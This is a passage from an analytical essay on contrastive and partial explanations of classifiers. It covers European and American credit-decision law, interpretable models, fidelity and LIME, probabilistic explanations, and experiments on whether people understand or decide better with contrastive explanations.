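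Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to give a lay reader a single contrasting data point, such as the same applicant with an income of £50,000. A program can compute this exactly using the real model, so the explanation has no limited region of accuracy that the reader must learn about. They acknowledge that the point may be irrelevant to the person who receives it. For example, a pensioner can't do much with the information that a higher salary would have led to an approval.

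A contrasting case shows exactly what the model does, but only for one input. One run of the model confirms that it would approve this applicant at £50,000, but not that this is the smallest change that would work, or that other applicants with the same income would get a loan. Still, readers can usually tell when a contrasting case is irrelevant and ask for another, while it is much harder for them to notice that a simplified model is wrong.

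### What European law accepts

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much of a computation a person is entitled to see. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, the opposite of the assessment the phone company had relied on.

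The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them (Article 15(1)(h)). An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought this had to include the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that her score could be checked.

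The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". However complex the calculation, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

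That last suggestion comes close to endorsing counterfactual inputs, but the Court left the decision to the Vienna judges and tied the suggestion to this kind of profiling. The Court also rejected the formula because a complex formula is hard to understand, and that reason doesn't apply to one short enough to fit in a sentence.

The Court also said that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The applicant who never learned about the missed payment would have a second remedy, because the same article of the GDPR separately entitles people to see their data and check that it is correct. The Court held that CK could ask why the actual assessment differed from the favorable score she had received, which is a contrastive question.

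The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that an affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken", so this right also requires only a partial explanation. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

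It isn't entirely clear when Article 86 of the AI Act applies. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in July 2026, then postponed the main requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act to 2 December 2027. These systems include credit scoring, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*. The new date is fixed, because the Council and Parliament rejected a proposal to make it depend on when technical standards are ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But the postponed requirements are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it isn't clear that the delay covers Article 86. Someone refused a loan by a fully automated system can rely more safely on the GDPR.

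### What American lenders have to say

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an application to give the specific principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the part of the rule under which a lender can't just tell applicants that they didn't reach a qualifying score. That statement doesn't help them, because it would be true of everyone the lender refused.

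The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer.

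The interpretation describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants as a whole. Here is an invented example with a passing score of 100.

| Factor | Applicant | Just passed (average) | Gap | All applicants (average) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
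| Payment history | 30 | 46 | 16 | 44 | 14 |
| Income | 25 | 30 | 5 | 48 | 23 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 26 | 1 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 22 | 120 | 40 |

The main reason for the refusal is payment history when the applicant is compared with people who only just passed, but income when the comparison is with all applicants. The first comparison is closer to the question "Why refused, not approved?" because it shows what separated this applicant from a barely successful one, but the lender is free to use either. Listing two reasons would remove most of the disagreement in this case, though their order would still differ.

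A partial explanation must also be accurate. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that turned down a mortgage applicant with good credit and sufficient income because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The bank wondered whether to give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal advises against this because it wasn't the actual reason. Although the two reasons sound similar, the applicant would need the actual one to know what evidence to bring next time.

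In a 2022 circular addressing machine learning, the CFPB said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The CFPB withdrew this circular and a later one on the same subject on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The regulation that the circulars interpreted still applies. It changed in July 2026, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, including the end of liability for policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent.

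Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the guidance has returned as Circular 2026-03, issued in May 2026, with much the same content as the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. The two circular numbers are similar enough that this may be a mistake, and this single column by the head of a risk-management company is weak evidence of a reversal. In November 2026 the watchdog group Better Markets complained that a federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

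European and American law both accept partial explanations, but of different kinds. An American notice can consist of a few factor names, while the Court of Justice had in mind something closer to "with this much more income, we would have said yes", which is more useful to somebody who wants to change the outcome. Their acceptance in law doesn't show that these are the best explanations available, since lawmakers also have to consider cost and trade secrets.

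### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for decisions such as bail and credit, organizations should use models that people can read in full, instead of choosing between a partial explanation and an unreadable complete one. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the reader usually can't tell which ones.

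Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the defendant dataset that Yin and colleagues used. Three if-then rules, using only age, sex and number of prior offenses, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables with meaningful columns, and that people too readily assume they must be less accurate.

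A defender of partial explanations can reply that the dilemma applies only to approximations, whereas "An income of £50,000 would have led to an approval" is true of the lender's model. Rudin answers that even a correct explanation may leave out so much that it makes little sense. The applicant who hears only about her income is a fair example.

Her argument is persuasive in credit and criminal justice, where the data are mostly in tables. If a readable model predicts as well, there is little reason to use an unreadable one and then explain it only in part. The argument is less convincing for photographs and free text, where the inputs are pixels and words rather than meaningful columns that short rules could use. People also ask contrastive questions about readable models. The zebra classifier is about as readable as a model can be, but someone who asks "Why zebra, not horse?" still wants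 to hear about stripes, not all nine weights. Because the model is readable, that person can then check the answer and look up anything it left out.

### Ruling out every alternative

Another objection is that an explanation of P should cover why the model rejected all the other classes, as the weight-of-evidence method tries to do. An answer about a single Q leaves out the rest, which could be dangerous in medicine. A doctor who asks a diagnostic program why it chose flu over a cold doesn't learn why it rejected meningitis, and may not have thought to ask.

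Explaining why a model chose P rather than Q can leave out other alternatives. This isn't a problem for a loan decision, which has only two outcomes. With many classes, the person can ask about other alternatives next, but a doctor who never thought of meningitis won't know to ask about it. It is better to answer the question and then add the alternatives that came close or would be dangerous to miss. A program can find the close ones from the class scores, but somebody who knows medicine has to say which ones are dangerous to miss. Explaining all 999 rejections in a model with a thousand classes would again make the explanation too long.

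### The auditor

An auditor can't rely on explanations of single decisions. To find out whether a lender treats two groups differently, she has to compare many decisions, including those that nobody complained about. She also shouldn't have to depend on reasons that the lender selected.

This objection is correct, but it concerns who should have access to the model, not what a good explanation to an applicant would contain. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would put a trade secret at risk.

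Even an auditor with full access won't learn much by reading millions of weights. She will produce her own partial explanations by running the model on chosen inputs, changing one feature at a time and comparing groups. Full access lets her choose the questions and check the answers. Liput recommends that lenders document how they turn a model's outputs into the reasons they send to customers, so that reviewers can validate those reasons independently.

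CK's case shows why somebody needs to be able to do this. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had weighted her data equally was short and easy to understand, but it was inconsistent with the refusal, and she had no way to find out why.

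## How much accuracy does a simpler explanation give up?

Unlike Dun & Bradstreet's statement to CK, some short explanations are wrong only some of the time. We can measure how often they are right by their fidelity, which is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the predictions an explanation implies match the model's. Size is harder to define, but counting the features an explanation mentions is usually good enough.

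An explanation has a fidelity only if it implies predictions that can be compared with the model's. "Stripes add 3 to the zebra score" leaves out information but is true of every striped animal, and it doesn't imply a class for any of them. "An animal is a zebra if it has stripes, and otherwise it isn't" implies a class for all eight possible animals, and one of the eight differs from the model's prediction. Leaving a condition out of a rule like this can make it false.

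| Animal's features | Model's prediction | "Zebra if striped" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Horse and tiger tie | Right |
| Mane | Horse | Right |
| Hooves | Horse | Right |
| Hooves, mane | Horse | Right |
| Stripes | Tiger | Wrong |
| Stripes, mane | Zebra | Right |
| Stripes, hooves | Zebra | Right |
| Stripes, hooves, mane | Zebra | Right |

"Zebra if striped" therefore has a fidelity of 7/8, and "zebra if striped, and hooved or maned" has a fidelity of 8/8. A rule with two features does no better than "zebra if striped". A rule that uses only stripes and hooves, for example, has to give the same answer for the animal with just stripes and the one with stripes and a mane, but the model classifies them differently. The best rule with no features ("never a zebra") matches the model on 5 animals, the best rules with one or two features match it on 7, and the best rule with three matches it on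 all 8.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs we count. In a zoo with 90 ordinary zebras and 10 tigers that have only stripes, the rules "zebra if striped" and "everything is a zebra" both have a fidelity of 0.90, though both are wrong about every tiger.

### Simplicity, domain and accuracy

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between the simplicity of an approximation, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there. The zebra classifier shows all three:

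| Rule | Domain | Features in the rule | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra if striped | All animals | 1 | 7 of 8 |
| Zebra if striped, and hooved or maned | All animals | 3 | 8 of 8 |
| Zebra if striped | Hooved animals | 1 | 4 of 4 |

The last rule is a little less simple than it looks, because readers can use it safely only if they know it is restricted to hooved animals. "Among hooved animals, zebra if striped" uses two features and covers only half of the possible animals. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers in explainable AI generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they hold.

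We can also shorten the rule by naming Q. Only stripes matter when choosing between zebra and horse, so "zebra beats horse if the animal is striped" is correct for all eight animals, with one feature and no restriction on the domain. But it answers only part of the question, because it doesn't compare zebra with tiger. Adding that comparison restores the exact three-feature rule.

This also suggests how small a difference between two classes must be for an explanation to ignore it. In the earlier example of inexact weights, the zebra weight minus the horse weight was 3.9 for stripes, 0.2 for hooves and −0.1 for the mane. With the same constant of −1, hooves and mane affect the margin but can never change which class scores higher. Leaving them out makes the explanation inexact about the size of the margin but does not reduce its fidelity.

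### LIME and the price of a local fit

LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, turned this trade-off into a formula:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $g$ is a simple substitute for it, usually a weighted sum of features. $L$ is $g$'s error on random variations of the input $x$, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variations close to $x$. $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, though in practice the user often just sets a maximum number of features.

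We can do this by hand for the striped animal. We score the model's output as 1 for zebra and 0 for anything else, allow one feature, and weight all eight animals equally. The best fit is 0.75 for striped animals and 0 for the rest, because three of the four striped animals are zebras. But the model's output for the animal we are explaining is 1. If we halve an animal's weight for each feature that differs from the one we are explaining, the fitted value for striped animals rises to 0.89. The number in the explanation therefore depends on how local we choose to make it.

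In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared LIME with their own methods. LIME kept to the limit on features but systematically failed to reproduce the model's output at the input it was explaining. MAPLE, another local approximation method, exceeded the limit and often failed to reproduce the output too.

Their own methods force the two to agree at that input. For the striped animal, this raises the fitted value from 0.75 to 1, which increases the average squared error over the eight animals from 0.094 to 0.125. Koriche and colleagues also report that LIME sometimes had the better average fit, which they attribute to LIME not having to be correct at the input in question. For a person who asked about one decision, being correct at that input seems more important than a better average fit.

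LIME can also give different answers to the same question, because it draws its variations at random. Ten random draws from the eight animals, with replacement, will miss the one with only stripes about 26% of the time, and then "zebra if striped" looks perfect. A hundred draws would almost never miss it. With hundreds of features, though, there are too many combinations for any practical sample to cover.

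### Guarantees that allow exceptions

An exact sufficient set avoids these problems, because its features guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, but it can be too long for people to keep in mind. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven separate items in mind, but only four or five if the items interact. Marques-Silva describes probabilistic explanations as a way to shorten exact ones by giving up some rigor.

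For an input $a$ that the classifier $\tau$ puts in class P, a probabilistic sufficient set $X$ must satisfy

$$\Pr_z\big(\tau(z)=P\;\big|\;z_X=a_X\big)\geq 1-\delta.$$

That is, the model assigns class P to at least a proportion $1-\delta$ of random inputs $z$ that share the features in $X$ with $a$. If $\delta=0$ and every input is possible, this matches the exact definition. If all eight animals are equally likely, the model classifies a random striped animal as a zebra with probability 0.75, so allowing $\delta=0.25$ shortens the explanation for the striped animal from two features to one.

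In an example from Koriche and colleagues, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, including the applicant's citizenship and the age of the account. Income and the ratio of debt to income are enough if we accept that 2% of applicants who match on those two would be refused. Marques-Silva's complaint about popular methods, that their explanations can also fit a refused loan, therefore applies to this shorter explanation too, but here we know how often it happens.

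The rule "zebra if striped" is wrong about one animal in eight overall but about one in four of the striped ones, so its rate of exceptions isn't simply 1 minus its fidelity. Koriche and colleagues call the error rate among inputs that share the cited features the relevance error. At worst, all of a rule's mistakes fall among those inputs, so the relevance error can't exceed the overall error divided by the proportion of inputs that share the features. Here that limit is 1/8 divided by 1/2, or 1/4, which equals the rule's relevance error.

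Most inputs close to the one being explained share the cited features, so for them the two errors are nearly the same. In the distribution Koriche and colleagues use, a number $\sigma$ controls how closely the inputs cluster, and the relevance error of an explanation with $k$ features is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times its overall error. With five features, the multiplier is 32 if every input is equally likely. It falls to 1.27 at $\sigma=3$, where each feature differs from its value in the explained input about 5% of the time.

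Allowing rare exceptions can shorten an explanation from 251 features to one. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the other 999 have a weight of 1 each, and the classifier says yes if the total is at least 1,250. For an input that has every feature, an explanation that guarantees a yes must include the first feature and any 250 of the others. The first feature alone gives a yes with a probability of at least 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 will be present by chance and only 250 are needed.

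This assumes that each of the other features is as likely to be present as absent. If each were present only one time in five, about 200 would be present on average, and the first feature alone would give a yes less than once in a thousand tries, even with the same explanation and model. A probabilistic guarantee is therefore meaningless without the distribution it is based on. A bank that draws its random applicants from all conceivable combinations of features may get a very different figure from one that uses its real customers.

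The choice of $\delta$ also affects how short an explanation can be. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, even for linear classifiers, a slightly stronger guarantee can require a far larger set. So even if an explanation with 5% exceptions is short, one with 4% may be much longer.

### Finding the features is harder

Allowing exceptions doesn't necessarily make a sufficient set easier to find. For exact sets, the simple loop that tries dropping each feature in turn works because adding a feature to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. That isn't guaranteed when exceptions are allowed, so the loop may fail.

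A model classifies an animal with stripes and a mane but no hooves as a zebra. Given only the stripes, the probability of zebra is 3/4. Adding that the animal has no hooves lowers it to 1/2, because only this animal and the tiger still match. Suppose the loop runs with $\delta=0.25$ and tests the mane first. Without the mane, the probability is 1/2, below the required 3/4, so the mane stays. The loop can then drop "no hooves" but not the stripes. It ends with stripes and mane, even though stripes alone would have been enough.

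A second pass would catch that mistake. In other cases, no single feature can be removed alone but several can be removed together, and there are quickly too many combinations to check. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that deciding whether a probabilistic set of a given size exists for a decision tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), even finding a set from which no more features can be removed is NP-hard for decision trees, although the exact version of that problem is tractable.

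With decision trees, it is hard to choose the features but easy to check a given choice. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) checks a choice by counting how many inputs reach each leaf. In its worked example, a tree with three features makes the same prediction for 21 of all 32 inputs, and for 15 of the 16 that have the same value for the third feature as the input being explained. An exact guarantee would need one more feature. The paper recommends settling for a set from which no single feature can be removed, and reports that in practice these sets often can't be shortened by removing several features at once either.

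Linear classifiers have the opposite difficulty. If each yes/no feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the best features to keep are those that push hardest towards the prediction. Computing the exact probability is intractable, but about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Subercaseaux and colleagues combine the feature ranking with sampling to find a smallest set for a probability close to the one requested. They acknowledge that this already takes a lot of computation with 500 features and fairly demanding settings.

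Bassan and colleagues found that the search gets easier if we look for one set of features that works well on average over a whole dataset. For the animal without hooves, adding hooves to stripes lowered the probability of getting the right zebra-or-not verdict from 0.75 to 0.5, but averaged over all eight animals, it raises that probability from 0.81 to 0.88. An extra feature never hurts on average, so the simple loop works again, even for neural networks if the dataset is fixed. The resulting set shows which features generally determine the model's predictions, but it doesn't explain why a particular animal is classified as a zebra.

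### Does a much simpler explanation have to be wrong somewhere?

A simpler explanation gives up some accuracy if it is a substitute for the whole model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures how complex a model is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. The paper proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also be a program for the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than the explanation's.

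The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an input nobody will ever enter. It also doesn't imply that a big model is complex in this sense. The zebra classifier stores twelve numbers, but the rule "striped, and hooved or maned" fully describes its zebra-or-not decisions. There is no general way to compute Kolmogorov complexity, so we usually can't tell how much a particular network could shrink without introducing errors. Even a very short program may be impossible for a person to read.

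(Another theorem in the paper is wrong. It concerns models that give random yes/no answers, and implies that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But one could store three quarters of the list and answer "no" to everything else, which would be wrong on only about an eighth.)

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This conclusion is too strong because it relies on worst-case error, which for a classifier is the same whether the explanation disagrees with it on one input in a quadrillion or on every input. Rao also assumes that the explanation has to predict the model's output for every input. The European and American rules on credit decisions require the reasons behind one decision, and a true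 statement about one decision can be as short as we like without contradicting the theorem. Rao accepts that a local explanation can be at least as accurate as a global one of the same complexity, since a rule that works everywhere also works near any one input.

### Teapots and vases

The formal results count features that already have names. Features in photographs are difficult even to count, as *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) shows. The study trained a network to tell teapots from vases. To explain why a photograph was classified as a teapot and not a vase, the method picked the vase photograph with the most similar representation in the network, then listed the "concepts" that mattered for classifying one photograph but not the other. Each concept was one of 512 internal units, which someone could try to name afterwards.

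The study ranked the concepts by their relevance to the prediction and divided them into four bands. The median explanation contained about 17 concepts in the most relevant band, and 40, 78 and 100 in the next three. The study concludes that highly relevant concepts lead to shorter explanations.

This result mostly follows from how the bands were defined. Each held a quarter of the total relevance, and it takes fewer highly relevant concepts to make up a quarter. The more useful finding is that even the shortest band had 17 concepts, although the paper suggests that "spout" might be enough to distinguish a teapot from a vase. Those 17 held only a quarter of the relevance, and the study didn't test how well they accounted for the network's choice.

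We don't know whether choosing a similar vase photograph made the explanations shorter, because the study didn't try less similar ones. Lipton's difference condition suggests that it should, since the explanation can leave out whatever the two photographs share.

The robustness tests are hard to interpret. Turning a photograph upside down barely changed the length of its explanation, except in the least relevant band. Rotating it by just 10 degrees changed the length more. Random noise changed the length in every band, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction, with shorter explanations reported in the results and longer ones in the discussion. Length is also a weak test of stability, as noted in the paper, because an explanation could stay the same length while every concept in it changed. The study had no human participants, so it didn't test whether anyone would find 17 concepts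 easier to understand than 100.

### Fidelity is not predictive accuracy

Rudin's dispute over whether interpretable models predict less accurately than complex ones is about how well a model matches the world, whereas fidelity is how well an explanation matches a model. A rule can classify a case correctly and still fail to match the model. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra lying in long grass, with its stripes visible but its hooves and mane hidden. The model classifies it as a tiger, while the rule "zebra if striped" correctly classifies it as a zebra. The rule classifies this animal better than the model does, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "tiger".

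A bank that replaces a complex model with a readable one may lose predictive accuracy, and has to test both on real outcomes to find out. It no longer needs an approximate explanation, because customers can see the actual rule. However, Marques-Silva points out that even models considered interpretable can produce needlessly long explanations. Suppose a decision tree tests for hooves first, then stripes, then a mane if there are no hooves. For an animal with stripes and a mane but no hooves, the tree's explanation is "no hooves, stripes, mane, therefore zebra". This has perfect fidelity, but "no hooves" is unnecessary because stripes and a mane guarantee the same answer with or without hooves.

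## Do people understand or decide better with contrastive explanations?

Finding out whether anybody can use an explanation takes experiments with people, because fidelity only measures how well the explanation matches the model. The results of these experiments conflict so far, partly because researchers have measured different things: which explanation people prefer, how well they think they understand a system, how well they can predict what it will do, and how good their own decisions are. Most of the systems tested were not trained classifiers, so some of the results may not apply to classifiers.

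### Guessing which Q somebody means

An explainer must know what Q is to contrast it with P, but people often leave Q out of their questions. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners infer the missing contrast. They divided 200 people in the United States into four groups and gave every group the same 15 short stories about everyday events, with no classifier involved. In one story, Sally opens a window in a hot room. The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three possible contrasts the questioner meant. The other groups each answered a different question about the stories: what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

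The answers about what could have happened instead best predicted the foils that the first group chose, accounting for 67% of the variation in those choices, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for what could happen next. Hindsight matters, for example, in the version of the story where Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to do something, but once Sally has opened the window, the natural contrast is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

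This result is less surprising than it looks, because asking what could have happened instead is nearly the same as asking for a foil. The stories also had no real questioner, so the study shows which foils people attribute to a questioner but not how often those attributions are correct.

It still gives a reason to doubt a common software default. When nobody names a foil, foil trees and the max contrast both use the class the model ranked second. For the striped animal, that class is horse, but a visitor who has just passed the tiger enclosure may well have expected a tiger.

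Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models, 50 times per story. The most frequent answer from Llama-3.1-70B matched the most frequent human answer in 12 of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2 matched in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Choosing at random among three options would match in about 5, so the two small models did little or no better than guessing. Newer models may do better. The models' answers about what could have happened instead also did not reliably predict the foils they chose. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot "why" may need to state the foil.

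### What the earlier experiments found

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, ran one of the first large comparisons. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system that chose an output from a few input values, much like a classifier. Some participants also saw explanations of why the system did what it did, and others saw explanations of why it didn't do something else. They then tested everyone's understanding. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. Participants who saw "why not" explanations understood the system less well than those who saw "why" explanations, but still performed adequately.

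A "why not" explanation covers only half of the contrast. Someone told "It isn't a horse because horses have no stripes" still has to work out what made the animal a zebra. This result may therefore count less against contrastive explanations than it seems to.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, distinguished the soundness of an explanation from its completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. A partial explanation is sound but incomplete, while a simplified imitation of a model may be complete but unsound. In a small laboratory study, people used a music recommender with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness, and the researchers assessed their mental models of how it worked.

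Completeness helped more than soundness. Adding certain kinds of information made people's mental models more accurate and made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, people found the task more demanding and lost trust in the explanations. The same group later recommended explanations that are sound and complete but don't overwhelm the reader, which is hard to do for a large model.

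The study is good evidence against partial explanations when someone wants to know how a system works in general. It is weaker evidence against them when someone asks why the system made one particular choice, because they don't need an accurate idea of the whole system.

Two other studies varied the size of an explanation without using foils. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules and asked them to predict the rules' output, check a suggested output, or say whether a change to the input would change the output. Newly defined terms made these tasks harder than repeated mentions of the same variable. So counting features gives only a rough idea of how hard an explanation is to use.

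Being able to predict a model's output doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. It predicted a number, so it wasn't a classifier. People could predict its output best when it had two features and visible weights, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to deal with.

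### Learning to decide without help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether people make better decisions after the explanations are gone. They analyzed data from 628 online participants, who were asked to choose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who exercises little, enjoys indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

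The researchers simulated an AI recommender so that they could control its mistakes. It was right in 10 of the 14 tasks, while unaided people are right about 30% of the time. For Natalie, it recommended Pilates. The ordinary explanation, which the paper calls "unilateral", listed everything in favor of Pilates: its intensity, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation began with the statement that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie. Its next point was that resistance training may build more muscle, and its only argument for Pilates was that Pilates does more for flexibility.

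To find the foil, Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on choices people made without help, and used it to predict the most likely choice other than the recommended one. They then subtracted the foil's weighted features from those of the recommended exercise, which divides the margin between the two among the features, and kept the features that differed. The language model GPT-4 turned the result into sentences.

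Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The table shows average results, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct during the 14 tasks | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |
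| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | 31% | – |

People who saw the predicted foil scored 8 percentage points higher on a five-question test than people who saw ordinary explanations, a gain of less than half a question per person. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). Researchers usually describe 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. The test came right after the training, so we don't know whether the gain would last.

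During the 14 tasks, accuracy and the rate at which people followed wrong recommendations were about the same for every kind of explanation. When the simulated AI's recommendation was wrong, people with AI help chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for unaided people facing the same questions. The design made it hard for a contrast to help in these cases, because the predicted foil was also wrong and usually a worse choice than the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing cases in which the foil is the better choice.

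The advantage over ordinary explanations may not be entirely due to the contrast. GPT-4 received a list of the features on which an expert's weights separated the two exercises when it wrote the contrastive explanations, but only the recommended exercise, the description of the person and the general features to consider when it wrote the ordinary ones. So the contrastive group may have received better information about what an expert would look for. But the explanations with random foils used the same kind of list, and their readers scored only 2 points higher than the ordinary group.

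Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who got fewer than 20% of the answers right or kept choosing the same exercise, but only if they had AI help. That would make AI help look better than it was when compared with no AI. It shouldn't affect comparisons between kinds of explanation, because the rule applied to all of them.

Some people also benefited more than others. With the predicted foil, people who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views got 52% right afterwards, and those who scored low got 42%. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned.

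This study is the best evidence here that a contrastive explanation can teach people something. Participants learned how to choose exercises, but they were not asked to predict what the recommender would suggest, so we don't know whether they understood it any better.

### Predicting what a system will do

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict whether a program, called an agent, would move up, down, left or right in a maze, or stay put. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. A fixed policy for this task is formally a classifier with five classes, although the researchers generated the policies at random instead of training them.

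Each explanation was a decision tree covering the whole maze. A complete tree gave the agent's action at every endpoint. A contrastive tree compared the agent with an imaginary player called Alice. Participants had to memorize Alice's policy, which was to move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the upper half, and stay put if something was in the way. The contrastive tree just read "same as Alice" wherever the agent would do what Alice does.

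Everyone used both kinds of tree. A small tree had four or five endpoints and a large one had nine or ten. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and expected most answers to be right, so they used response time as the main measure.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Which was faster | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | 86% | 80% |
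| Small | Large | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. The differences in speed were clearer. Narayanan and colleagues don't report standardized effect sizes, but their test statistics imply that the complete tree's advantage was roughly 0.6 standard deviations when both trees were large and 0.4 when only the contrastive tree was large. (For the comparison between two large trees, the main text gives a *p*-value of 0.0074 and the appendix gives 0.000074. The appendix's value fits the test statistic, and the result is significant either way.) People also rated small complete trees as easier to use than contrastive trees of either size.

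The complete explanation was better on at least one measure whenever it was no larger than the contrastive one. When the contrastive tree was half the size of the complete one, the two did equally well. The paper describes complete explanations as generally preferred, but this claim is based more on response times and difficulty ratings than on people's stated preferences.

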